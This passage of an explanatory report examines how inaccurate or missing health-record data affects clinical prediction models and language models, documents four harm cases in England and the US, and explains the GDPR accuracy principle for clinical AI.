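When the new version's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Depending on the health system, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour, so they had no usable score in time. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

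### Correct diagnoses with the wrong date

Developers can also introduce errors when they date the diagnoses in a model's training data. The diagnosis codes that hospital staff compile after discharge may cover the whole stay without the date of each diagnosis. Developers then have to choose a date, and the day of admission is an easy choice. With that date, a model meant to make a prediction six hours into the stay learns from diagnoses that doctors made days later.

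*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how backdated diagnoses affected a model that predicted which of 131,007 hospital patients would die by the day after discharge. With backdated diagnoses in both the training and test data, the model's AUROC at six hours was 0.965. When the same model was given only the information available at six hours, its AUROC fell to 0.642. A model trained only on information available at the time reached 0.829.

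Backdating made the model look almost perfect but left it worse than one trained on correct dates, because training led it to rely on entries that do not exist yet when a doctor needs the prediction. Smaller timing errors had much less effect. Using the time when staff took a blood sample instead of the later time when the result arrived changed the AUROC by no more than 0.012. The experiment used only one simple type of model, and others may be affected differently.

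### What happens when researchers damage the data on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which entries in a real dataset are wrong. Researchers therefore take data they assume to be correct, add errors at a known rate and measure how the predictions change.

*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) reports an experiment with 745,380 synthetic patient records and a model that predicts falls. The researchers trained the model on clean data and damaged the test data in five realistic ways. They emptied some columns as if a data transfer had failed, removed nursing assessments for certain age groups, put patients in the wrong fall-risk category, and added typing errors to diagnosis codes. They also subtracted 100 years from some patients' ages, as happens when a system stores only two digits of the birth year and reads 1926 as 2026.

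| Share of affected entries that were wrong or missing | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.879 |
| 1% | 0.878 |
| 5% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 0.856 |
| 25% | 0.826 |
| 50% | 0.776 |

The model tolerated damaged data remarkably well, probably for two main reasons. First, many of the 44 columns in the records presumably overlapped, so a patient with a missing nursing assessment still had diagnoses and an age that pointed to a similar risk. Second, most of the damaged columns contained blanks instead of false values, and the model treated blanks as a separate category. But AUROC is an average over the whole group, so it barely changes when 1% of entries are damaged, even though a patient in their nineties whose recorded age has become negative may get a badly wrong score.

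In *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025) found that models predicting dementia became less accurate as errors in their training data increased. They used the diagnosis codes of 6,794 people aged 55 and over from All of Us, a large American research database. They changed between 5% and 30% of the entries, either by switching them at random or by adding only false diagnoses, and trained three kinds of model on each altered version. Accuracy fell for every kind of model and both types of error.

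The weights the models gave individual conditions changed far more. In one model, the strongest predictor of dementia had a weight of 0.98 in the original data, 0.37 with 5% of entries changed, and 0.10 with 10% changed. Another predictor's weight fell from 0.83 to 0.05 with 5% changed, so a researcher looking for risk factors in the damaged data would have missed it.

The rarity of the conditions probably explains much of this. If 20 people in 1,000 have a condition, switching 5% of all the entries at random removes one true case and adds 49 false ones. Of the 68 people now recorded as having the condition, 49 do not have it. Mistakes in a real practice are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so the experiment may exaggerate the damage from a given error rate.

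The two experiments differ mainly in where the errors were. The fall model was trained on clean data and received flawed data only in use, whereas the dementia models were trained on data containing errors. In practice, errors usually occur in both places. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) warns that correcting training data by hand may be of no benefit if the software can't repeat the corrections in live use. The model would then have been trained on better records than it receives in use.

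The effect of errors also depends on whether they are random. *Towards artificial intelligence-based disease prediction algorithms* recommends screening patients by rank where possible, because random errors can distort the estimate of one patient's risk but do not systematically bias the ranking. Systematic errors in the recorded outcome are more dangerous because they can undermine the model's validity. This distinction is sound, but random errors can still do harm. In the dementia experiment, they lowered the AUROC, a measure of ranking, so the order became less reliable for all patients even though the errors favoured no group.

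Models tolerate errors best when the errors are few and random, when other entries contain some of the same information as the wrong ones, and when users need only a rough ranking of a large group. In the intensive-care study of delayed vital signs, for instance, adding noise to particular pairs of vital signs changed the performance of the researchers' own models by less than 0.003 on a scale of 0 to 1. Models handle errors badly when a single entry strongly affects the result, when the condition is rare, or when the errors are concentrated in one group, such as patients whose previous hospital used different codes.

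### Language models that read faulty records

Because language models read the notes themselves, they could in principle detect when two entries contradict each other, which a formula cannot do. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they are good at finding facts in a record but much worse at recognising when the record is unclear.

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave language models the records of 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. Half of the records covered 14 years or more. The models answered 1,664 questions on topics such as tumour type and treatment. The best model, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, answered 95.3% correctly. A cancer specialist reviewed its 78 answers that automatic marking had rejected and found clinically significant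 errors in 48. That is about 3% of all answers, or roughly one error for every four patients, although some records may have had several.

The models did best with facts that a pathology report states outright and worst with the order of events. To determine whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, a model has to find two events in different parts of the record and compare their dates. The models' accuracy on this question ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%. In 16 cases, the best model answered one version of a question correctly but gave a clinically significant wrong answer to another version with the same meaning.

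The 3% is probably too low as a guide to faulty records. The specialist who wrote the reference answers repeated the work two months later and gave the same answer to 87.4% of the questions. Saukkoriipi and colleagues dropped the rest, which likely included many questions where the record was ambiguous. The reference answers also came from the records, so if the model repeated an error in the record, its answer counted as correct. However, newer models would probably find more of the facts.

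*CareTransition-Audit* (2026) tested how language models handle ambiguity by having them check discharge summaries against a list of questions, with "yes", "no" and "unclear" as possible answers. Where a clinician had chosen "unclear", the models often gave a definite answer. No model recognised more than 26% of the unclear cases, and when the models did answer "unclear", the clinician agreed at most 8% of the time. The models were given no examples, which may have made the task harder. Still, if a summary replaces "unclear" with "yes", readers lose an important warning that the notes are ambiguous.

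False information can mislead a model even when correct information is available. *DynamicDx* (2026) gave models a video of a patient and answers about the patient's history, and had them order tests and make a diagnosis. The researchers reversed some of the answers but left the test results unchanged. With 80% of the answers reversed, every model became less accurate, and ordering more tests did not make up for it. A real history is unlikely to be that inaccurate. The models also couldn't ask follow-up questions that might have exposed the contradictions, though a model that reads a stored record usually can't question the patient either.

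Models may also accept made-up details. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* cites research in which models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical information in up to 82% of cases. Only two of the review's own 11 studies measured how often models invented information.

### Errors that return through machine-written summaries

Suppose a doctor writes "possible heart failure, await scan", and the scan turns out to be normal. A language model summarises the notes and lists heart failure among the patient's conditions. A busy clinician signs the summary. Months later, another model reads the record and finds heart failure in what appears to be a recent document, and a risk score adds points for it. The old note still records the doubt, but the newer, shorter summary is easier to find. Each further summary can seem to confirm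 the diagnosis, even though they all go back to the first doctor's suspicion.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studies how padded notes and overstated diagnoses affect the language models that later read them. Under its scoring guide, a summary's accuracy score drops from five points to three if the summary contains one clear error or states a finding more confidently than the treating clinician did.

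Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how a model's previous estimate affects its next one. Using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, they asked models to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In one version of the test, the model received only the patient's current data, and in the other it also received its own previous estimate. The previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%, and made no difference in the rest.

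They then kept the current data the same and changed only the earlier estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26 percentage points. A second experiment, on patients who might need drugs to support their blood pressure, gave almost the same result (24 points). Some reliance on an earlier assessment is reasonable, since it may reflect information that is no longer in view, but here the researchers had made up the number.

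An estimate that is too high may be especially hard to correct. Strong evidence that a patient's breathing was getting worse raised the main model's estimate by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by only 26. Part of this difference arises because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, but some remained after Zeng and Zhang allowed for that. Instructions to consider the current evidence first, or not to rely on the earlier figure, did not solve the problem.

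All eight models in the main comparison were fairly small, and the one the researchers studied most closely was barely better than chance at predicting who would need a ventilator. Larger models may give more weight to the patient's data, although within the model families they compared, the larger model was not always less affected.

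## What harm has been documented?

In four cases from England and the United States, software worked from wrong or missing health data. Two of the cases each involved about a quarter of a million people, but investigators have confirmed harm to very few. Many of the errors were small, and staff or patients caught others in time. It is also hard to find out afterwards how a wrong score or missing warning affected a particular patient, and at least one of the organisations was slow to try.

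| Case | Period | People | Who these people are | Effects on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-risk scores, England | 2009–2016 | 260,000–270,000 | Patients whose scores might need review | Wrong scores in both directions |
| Drug safety checks, US veterans | From October 2020 into 2024 | About 250,000 | Patients with any prescription or allergy entered in a new records system | One missed medicine that led to an emergency visit |
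| AI-written summary, London | 2025 | 1 | A healthy man with a false diabetes entry | Brief worry and a needless invitation |
| Screening invitations, England | 2008–2024 | 5,261 | People who missed invitations | Missed screening; about ten deaths with no proven link |

### Heart-risk scores from mistranslated codes

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs used the result to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Many English practices ran the formula inside SystmOne, a records system from the company TPP. SystmOne's calculator took its data from the patient's record, and practices could also search for patients with high scores.

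The formula was sound, but the data fed into it was wrong. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports two causes given by TPP. Some clinical codes were already missing from the tool before TPP built it into SystmOne. There were also errors in the code mapping, the table that translates between the tool's vocabulary, Read 2, and SystmOne's, CTV3. Such errors can hide a patient's condition from the formula or add one the patient does not have. The UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, the MHRA (2016), confirmed that scores could be too high or too low.

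According to NHS England's letter to practices, which the GP magazine Pulse published as *In full*, the mapping errors did not affect the score if a doctor cleared the pre-filled fields and typed in the patient's history by hand. They did not affect the online version of QRISK2 either. This indicates that the fault was in the pre-filled data rather than the formula.

TPP identified the errors in April 2016 and alerted GPs on 29 April. According to Pulse, the first notice covered only scores since October 2015, but the fault turned out to go back to 2009. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) gives an MHRA estimate that the fault could have affected 35% of practices. TPP asked GPs to stop using the calculator, and the MHRA announced in June that the problem was fixed. The fault probably lasted so long because its results were plausible enough that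 a doctor who saw a risk of 9% had no obvious reason to suspect that it should be 12%.

The total of 260,000 to 270,000 patients averages about 100 for each of 2,600 practices. NHS England said that an average practice might need to review roughly 100 patients at most, and expected that many of them would not need an appointment. TPP said that the error had pushed only a "handful" of patients' scores across a treatment threshold. If that meant five patients at each practice, the total would be 13,000.

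The threshold itself had changed during those years. Until 2014, national guidance recommended statins from a ten-year risk of 20%, and after that from 10% if changes in lifestyle did not work or were unsuitable. NHS England asked practices to review four groups in this order:

1. patients not on statins whose score had been below 20% and was now 20% or more, or who had a condition that calls for statins whatever the score;
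2. patients not on statins whose score had been below 10% and was now between 10% and 20%;
3. patients on statins whose score had been at least 10% and was now lower;
4. patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had been below 20% and was now 20% or more.

Three of the four groups may have missed a treatment, and only the third may have received one unnecessarily.

The review could not establish exactly who had been harmed. The corrected calculator used each patient's current data, so a higher score might come from the old error or from several more years of age and illness. Statins also lower the cholesterol reading used in the formula, so for patients taking them, a new score below 10% could mean that they had never needed the drug or that it was working. NHS England advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score. The patients could stay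 on statins, or stop and have their score recalculated every year.

The MHRA judged the overall risk to the affected patients to be low, which fits NHS England's statement that the average difference between old and new scores was fairly small. However, an average doesn't show how scores changed for patients near a treatment threshold. The MHRA's notice gives no count of patients who went without treatment, had side effects from statins they did not need, or had a heart attack after a falsely low score.

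### Wrong drug numbers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. In October 2020 it began to replace its old records system with one from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. By 2023 five sites had switched, while 166 medical centres still used the old system. Veterans can use any of them, so a doctor using the old system may treat someone whose prescriptions are in the new one.

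An automated safety check should protect such patients. When a doctor prescribes a drug at a site with the new system, the software sends the drug's identification number to a central database. When another doctor later prescribes something at a site with the old system, that system fetches the numbers to check the new drug against the patient's other medicines and allergies.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) traces wrong drug records in a central database to an error in Oracle's software. When the mail-order pharmacy processed several of a patient's prescriptions together, the database could receive the same number for different drugs. The patients still got the right medicines, and the new system's own records were correct. But the old system relied on the copy in the central database,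 so it could miss a dangerous combination or warn about a drug that the patient did not take.

The fault went unnoticed for more than two years. On 31 March 2023, a clinician at a site with the old system received an interaction warning for two drugs that staff there realised did not interact. A missing warning would have been much harder to notice than this false one. The inspectors also learned that the original tests had checked whether data reached the database, but not whether they were correct when the old system read them.

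Oracle corrected the software within a week, but the database still held wrong numbers for about 120,000 patients, some 67,000 of whom had also received prescriptions at sites with the old system. In November 2023 a VA pharmacy council withdrew its request for Oracle to send corrected data, reasoning that the prescriptions would soon expire. Its chairman, Robert Silverman, defended the decision at a February 2024 hearing, published as the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (2025). He said that no process existed for resending the data, and that building one would have taken about six months and drawn money and attention from other repairs. The VA instead deactivated entries as they aged, and expected to deactivate the last wrong ones in August 2024.

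#### What the 250,000 means

While looking into the wrong numbers, the department found more faults in the same connection. Some medicines and allergies were missing from the database, some appeared twice, and some were incorrect. Prescriptions that had ended could appear as current, and allergy warnings could fail to appear or appear for the wrong drug.

The department could not work out which patients these faults affected, so it classed everyone with a prescription or an allergy entered at a site with the new system as at risk. About 190,000 people had a prescription, 126,000 had an allergy and 68,000 had both, for a total of roughly 250,000 people. David Case, the deputy inspector general, explained at the hearing that they were at risk if they went to a site with the old system. Many of them may never have received a wrong warning or missed a correct one, so the figure does not support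 the subcommittee chairman's earlier statement that 250,000 veterans "have been having these problems".

Oracle and the inspector general also disagreed about whether the remaining faults had been fixed. Mike Sicilia, an Oracle executive, told the committee that the company had delivered ten data files between May and November 2023 to correct the database. Case replied that, as far as the inspector general's office knew, the remaining faults still had no fix. Sicilia also said he was "not sure that we broke anything here" and blamed the complexity of connecting several systems.

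#### The missing prednisone

The VA Office of Inspector General described one patient affected by inaccurate data. A brain injury had left this person with too little cortisol, a hormone the body needs to cope with stress. A lack of cortisol can become life-threatening, and the treatment is daily prednisone to replace it.

In spring 2023 the patient was due to enter a residential treatment programme that used the old records system. Four days before admission, a pharmacist compared the patient's medicines with the data from the new system. The latest prednisone prescription, about a month old, was missing. The patient's spouse, who helped with medicines and memory, took no part in the discussion.

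On the day of admission, a nurse practitioner went through the list again, and the patient did not know what some of the medicines were for. According to the available data, the prednisone had ended at least three months earlier, so the nurse practitioner did not prescribe it. The nurse practitioner also overrode the software's false interaction warning about two other drugs.

By the fifth day, the patient felt faint and alternated between being withdrawn and angry. The patient told a nurse that the prednisone was a lifelong medication and tried to find the prescription on a mobile phone. Staff called an ambulance. An emergency department gave the patient prednisone and new prescriptions, and the patient returned that evening.

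The missing entry was only one of the causes. Staff could have found the prescription in a separate viewer that shows records from both systems, and the spouse might have mentioned it. But two people checked the medicines as they were supposed to, and both used a list that lacked the most important medicine.

#### Whether anyone suffered a harmful interaction

At the February 2024 hearing, a congressman asked how many veterans the drug interactions had harmed. Neil Evans, who led the records programme, answered, "We have not found an instance of harm". His answer covered only drug interactions, so it does not contradict the prednisone case, in which a prescription was missing.

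The answer is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the department had not yet searched systematically. In December 2023, one of its health leaders knew of no comprehensive plan to review the care of affected patients. The inspectors also examined 566 pharmacy safety reports from Columbus, Ohio. Among those linked to known faults or poor usability, the local safety manager had rated none as major harm or worse. These reports do not settle the question either, because Columbus used the new system and the faulty checks took place at sites with the old one.

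There are also reasons to think harmful interactions were rare. Pharmacists and doctors know many dangerous combinations without a computer. From March 2023 the department told staff to check medicines by hand for patients who had been to a site with the new system. Evans said an on-screen reminder identified these patients. The inspectors doubted that staff could keep up the manual checks, because many veterans take ten to twenty medicines or more.

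In May 2025 the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation that the department review affected patients for harm. Its list of closed recommendations does not include a result. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony from Congress's audit office in November 2026, reports that 13 more sites switched to the new system in 2026 and that 26 more are planned for 2027. Before the first of these sites switched, a speaker at a U.S. House hearing said that VA pharmacists still had trouble with tools for monitoring drug interactions.

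### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, an annual check for people with diabetes. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the man briefly feared he had undiagnosed diabetes, then decided the letter must be an administrative mistake. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his notes with him. He then asked for his full medical record.

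The false information came from a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that GP practices use to process incoming documents such as hospital letters. The tool suggests clinical codes and a summary, and a member of staff is supposed to check them before saving. The man had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary did not mention this. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City, described chest pain and breathlessness, gave the likely cause as angina from heart disease, and listed type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses.

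The address looks like placeholder text, which a language model might invent or copy from a sample document. This suggests that the tool had not simply misread a real letter. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions about the case.

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, called it "a one-off case of human error". Noble said the employee checking the summary had noticed the mistakes and started to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS worker objected that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

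Both accounts can be true. The employee made the last mistake, but only because the tool had produced a false summary. Noble also stressed that a person must review every document before filing, so the practice depended on that one check. It is harder to judge whether this was a one-off, because the NHS did not say how many summaries the practice had processed or how often staff had to correct them.

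The known harm is small. The man had a worrying evening and an appointment he did not need. Nolan presumes that the false summary led to the invitation, but nobody has published the steps between them. The false entries for heart disease and medicines could have done more harm. If he had arrived at an emergency department unconscious, staff might have treated him as a diabetic with heart disease.

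### Screening invitations that never went out

The NHS invites people to routine screening based on their age and sex. The invitations don't use a risk score, but they still depend on accurate data, because the screening systems can invite only people whose records they hold.

When someone registers with a new GP practice, the registration passes their details to the screening systems. Digital Health's *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* (2025) explains how this failed for 5,261 people, sometimes as far back as 2008. The NHS's administrative support service had sent some registrations back to practices with questions, and nobody completed those registrations. In other cases, the practice never sent the final confirmation.

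Patients had little chance of noticing the fault. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Patient Screening Invitations* (2025) explains that it affected only the transfer to the screening systems, and that people could still use other NHS services. Nobody told them that their registration was incomplete. A person could therefore see the same GP for years without knowing that the screening systems did not have their details.

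The fault affected screening for bowel, breast and cervical cancer, and for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. How many invitations a person missed depended on the programme. The breast programme invites women every three years between 50 and 71, so a woman who changed practice at 50 in 2008 could have missed at least five invitations by 2024. The aneurysm programme invites men at 65.

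The NHS discovered the problem in 2024, after a few patients told their GPs that they had never received an invitation. In March 2025 it announced that it was writing to everyone affected. It apologised and offered catch-up screening, even to people who had since passed the age limit.

About ten of those affected may have died since, but it is not clear whether screening could have prevented any of the deaths. This would be hard to prove even with full medical records, because screening does not find every cancer and some people would not have accepted the invitation. However, all 5,261 people are known to have missed screening, which sets this case apart from the two larger ones.

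### What kinds of harm the cases show

Missed treatment or screening is the most common kind of harm in these cases, and it can be the most serious. It includes the prednisone, the screening invitations, and the statins that GPs did not offer because a score was too low. NHS England's letter on QRISK2 cited an estimate that wider use of statins could prevent 8,000 deaths, 28,000 heart attacks and 16,000 strokes a year in England. Those figures cover everyone who might benefit, not the patients with wrong scores, but they show why a falsely low score can matter.

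Late data can have similar effects. An IT upgrade at an NHS trust in Kent delayed more than 9,000 letters to GPs by up to three weeks, leaving the GPs' records out of date until the letters arrived. Of these letters, 900 concerned urgent follow-ups.

Reports of wrong treatment are less common. Some people probably took statins because their score was wrong, although the review could not identify them with certainty. An employee told The Spokesman-Review that a patient in the VA's new system had received the wrong dose of a heart medicine after outside test results were delayed. The account comes from one person, and the case involved no automated score, but a dosing formula would have lacked the same test results.

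None of the four cases involved an outright refusal of care. The only reports of refused care are the unverified ones in the Healthwatch survey. Refusals of insurance cover are harder to attribute to bad data. An insurer's software may reject a claim because an entry is wrong or because the model is poor, and the patient gets the same rejection letter either way. Somebody would have to correct the entry and run the software again to tell which was the cause.

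An error can cause distress without changing anyone's treatment, so distress can affect far more people than physical injury does. The man in London worried about a disease he did not have. The 5,261 people who missed screening had to wonder whether an undetected cancer was growing. Staff suffer too. Of the 47 pharmacy employees the inspectors surveyed in Columbus, 36 said morale had fallen since the new system arrived. One employee linked much of the decline to the fear of harming a patient.

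Lost trust can cause further harm. After the QRISK2 fault became public, William Beeby, a GP on the British doctors' negotiating committee, told Pulse that some patients would stop taking their statins, others would ask their doctor about their real risk, and doctors would lose confidence in the tool. The MHRA told patients to keep taking their medicines, apparently because it expected that some might stop. A patient who needed statins but stopped taking them because of the news would have been harmed even if their own score had been correct.

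### Why harm goes uncounted

The QRISK2 case shows the main difficulty in documenting harm, which is identifying the patients who were harmed. Suppose that 1,000 people have a true ten-year risk of 12%, but a faulty calculator gives each of them 9%, so nobody offers them statins. About 120 will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. If statins would have prevented a quarter of these, the fault caused 30. But nobody can tell which 30, because the heart attacks and strokes that statins would have prevented look the same as the others. A hospital that investigates its patients one by one might well conclude that the calculator harmed nobody.

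Many faults also leave no visible sign. An unnecessary invitation or a false warning gives somebody a reason to ask questions, as happened in London and at the VA, but people usually don't notice when an invitation or warning is missing. The screening fault came to light only because a few people knew they should have heard from the NHS. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent errors that add false information, compared with errors that leave information out.

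Organisations can find harm much more easily if they know exactly whose data were wrong. In Columbus, nurses pressed a button labelled "complete" when they finished checking a patient's medicines, not knowing that it cancelled the prescription. More than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients disappeared this way, and the software did not notify the prescribers. Once the hospital understood the problem, it had a specific list of orders to review. The VA had no such list for the faulty connection between its record systems and knew only that 250,000 people might have been affected.

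Reluctance to tell patients about a fault makes undercounting worse, because patients who don't know about it can't connect it with something that happened to them. In 2023, a VA review team drafted a letter that told patients of "some issues" with how the record systems communicated and asked them to bring their medicines to appointments. The inspectors objected that it did not explain the risk of harm. A VA health leader told them that not calling the letter a large-scale disclosure would let the department send it to fewer people and avoid having to notify Congress and the media. By September 2023, about six months after the discovery, the patients still had not heard about the problem. In November 2024, the inspector general closed the recommendation to notify them.

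Reporting systems can also miss the cause. If a practice files the London case under human error, a later search for AI faults will not find it. According to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, the VA's inspectors later found that the department had no mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The department had still authorised two AI chat tools for use with patient information, without coordinating with its patient safety centre.

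Public discussion can overstate harm because headlines and politicians tend to repeat the number of people exposed to a fault, which is usually much larger than the number harmed. For example, Pulse reported that "hundreds of thousands" of patients might have wrongly started or missed statins, although NHS England expected most of those affected to need no further action after review. The number of people harmed in the QRISK2 and VA cases lies between the few confirmed injuries and the exposure totals of about a quarter of a million, and the published evidence does not narrow that range much.

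### Who is likely to bear more of it

None of the investigations compared harm between groups of patients, but the way each fault worked suggests who was most exposed.

Three of the four cases involved people who move between providers. The screening fault affected people who had registered with a new practice. The VA fault endangered veterans who used sites with different systems, such as those who travel south for the winter. In the QRISK2 case, an NHS data agency had to trace patients who had moved from a SystmOne practice to one with different software. People who move home often, such as students and tenants on short leases, may therefore face a higher risk than those who stay with one doctor.

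Patients who take many medicines or have many long-term conditions are also at greater risk. Each additional medicine adds an entry that can be wrong and may interact with other medicines in a way that software fails to detect. These patients are more likely to need care from several hospitals, whose systems then have to exchange data.

A registration error that kept a person's details out of the screening systems could cause a woman to miss more invitations than a man, because women are eligible for three of the four affected screening programmes and men for two. The NHS has not published a breakdown of the 5,261 people by sex.

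A patient's ability to notice an error also matters. The man in London was young, knew he did not have diabetes, and requested his full record. The NHS worker who disputed the human error explanation told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not realise something was wrong. The veteran who needed prednisone knew the diagnosis and dose but had a brain injury, and could not find the prescription on the phone until already feeling faint.

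## What does the GDPR's accuracy principle require of clinical AI?

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires controllers, such as hospitals and GP practices, to take reasonable steps to keep personal data correct and current enough for each use, including use by software. It does not require error-free records. Its consequences for clinical AI depend on a few phrases in this one-sentence rule.

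### Fifty years of similar wording

Biasin traces the accuracy principle to the US Privacy Act of 1974, which required federal agencies to keep records accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough "to assure fairness to the individual" when making decisions about someone. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a principle that personal data should be "accurate, complete and kept up-to-date" as far as the purposes they were used for required. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 applied a similar rule to automatic processing in 1981. The EU adopted the principle in its 1995 Data Protection Directive and kept it in the GDPR.

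Biasin reports that the legal scholars Hallinan and Borgesius called the accuracy principle a "crocodile of data protection", because it is ancient and has hardly evolved. They also observed that courts and scholars had made little effort to work out what it means. A hospital that wants detail therefore has to rely largely on regulators' guidance and judgments from other fields.

Unlike the American and OECD texts, Article 5(1)(d) does not mention completeness, but missing data can still breach it. German IT lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary, *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, says incomplete data may be inaccurate if they create a false impression or could lead to a wrong decision. An empty allergy list does both if the software treats it as "no allergies".

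### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) both treat data as inaccurate if they are incorrect or misleading on a matter of fact, a test the ICO takes from the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. For clinical AI, "misleading" may matter more than "incorrect". A blood pressure reading taken from a man with a broken leg can be correct but misleading about his usual blood pressure. A doctor would discount the reading, but a formula that receives only the number can't account for the injury.

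Data must also be, "where necessary, kept up to date". Whether this is necessary depends on the use. In the ICO's examples, an employer has to update the payroll after a pay rise, but a shop with a record of a one-off order need not keep checking the customer's address. Some data should never change. Thomas Helbing cites the Court of Justice's 2017 *Nowak* judgment, under which exam answers reflect what a candidate knew at the time of the exam. Likewise, a blood result from 2019 stays accurate after the patient recovers. A medication list that feeds drug-interaction alerts is more like the payroll, because the alerts work only if the list is current.

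Controllers must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, and they can't wait for a complaint. Thomas Helbing bases this on the Court's *Huber* judgment of 2008, which predates the GDPR. He adds that controllers must organise their work so that staff notice information that casts doubt on stored data and pass it to someone who can correct the entry. Suppose a patient tells a nurse that he has quit smoking, but the nurse can record this only in the free-text notes. If the risk score is calculated only from the coded field, it will be wrong even though the practice has the correct information.

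The ICO says an organisation must make sure that data it compiles itself is correct. When somebody else supplies the data, the organisation must record the information and its source accurately, take reasonable steps to check the information, and consider any challenge carefully. A hospital that lets an AI scribe draft its notes is presumably compiling the data itself, so it would have to make sure the notes are correct and could not treat the scribe as an outside source.

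The accuracy principle requires organisations to correct wrong data "without delay", but it doesn't set a number of days. The ICO tells them to do so "as soon as possible" after they discover the problem. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which is not subject to the GDPR, expected to keep some wrong drug numbers for about 16 months after it discovered the fault. A European hospital would find it hard to defend such a delay, even if it had told staff to check medicines by hand in the meantime.

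The ICO accepts that a misdiagnosis may remain in a patient's record after doctors have corrected it, because it explains the treatment the patient received, but the record must not mislead anyone about the facts. Software that calculates a risk score from diagnosis codes alone needs the correction in a form it can read, because a note beside the code saying the diagnosis was wrong would help a doctor but wouldn't change the score.

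Copies of inaccurate data also need correcting. When a controller corrects data at a person's request, Article 19 requires it to tell the recipients. Thomas Helbing points out that the article's wording does not cover corrections a controller makes on its own initiative. He argues that the accuracy and fairness principles require reasonable efforts to inform recipients of those corrections too, at least for data of some significance. Without such efforts, a GP could remove a false diabetes code while a hospital's software went on using it.

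### Why accuracy depends on purpose

Controllers must judge the accuracy of personal data "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this test in *Deldits* (case C-247/23), which concerned an asylum register.

The CJEU's press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) summarises its judgment of 13 March 2025 in the case of VP, an Iranian national who obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014. Hungary granted that status on the basis of VP's transgender identity and certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology, which stated that VP was born female and had a male gender identity. The asylum authority nevertheless registered VP as female. In 2022 VP asked it to correct the entry, relying on the same certificates. The authority refused because VP had not proved that they had undergone gender reassignment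 surgery.

The Court held that whether data are accurate and complete depends on the purpose for which the controller collected them. If the gender entry was meant to identify VP, it would appear to refer to the gender in which VP lived rather than the one assigned at birth. The Court left the Hungarian court to establish the purpose. It also ruled that Hungary could not refuse a correction on the ground that its law had no procedure for recognising a transgender identity.

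The same reasoning applies to health care, although the judgment did not concern it. A hospital may use one field for "sex" to address a letter, choose the normal range for a blood test and decide whom to invite for cervical screening. These uses require different facts about a transgender patient, so one entry may be accurate for the letter but not for the screening invitation.

The *Deldits* ruling refers to the purpose of collection, whereas Article 5(1)(d) refers to the purposes of processing. In an asylum register the two are usually the same. In clinical AI they often differ, because a doctor recorded the data to treat a patient and the software uses it to make a prediction. The wording of the article suggests that the data must be accurate for the prediction too. If only the original purpose counted, a hospital could feed ten-year-old entries into a risk score and call them accurate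 because they were good enough for the doctor at the time. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also takes the broader view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the accuracy principle, it applies the duty to each specific purpose and throughout the operation of the system.

#### What evidence a controller may demand

The Court also held that a controller may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required" to show that the data are inaccurate, but may never demand proof of surgery (*CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment*, EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2025). It found that such a demand undermines the essence of the rights to personal integrity and private life, and is unnecessary because a medical certificate may be enough. A state can restrict the right to rectification only through legislation, but Hungary's requirement appeared to be an administrative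 practice.

A hospital can therefore ask a patient for a discharge letter before it removes a diagnosis. A practice would find it harder to justify asking a man for a blood test to prove he no longer smokes if it took his word when it recorded him as a smoker.

### "Smoker, 2014"

Suppose a GP recorded a patient as a smoker in 2014. The patient quit in 2017, but the practice never asked him about smoking again. The entry's accuracy in 2026 depends on how the reader or the software interprets it.

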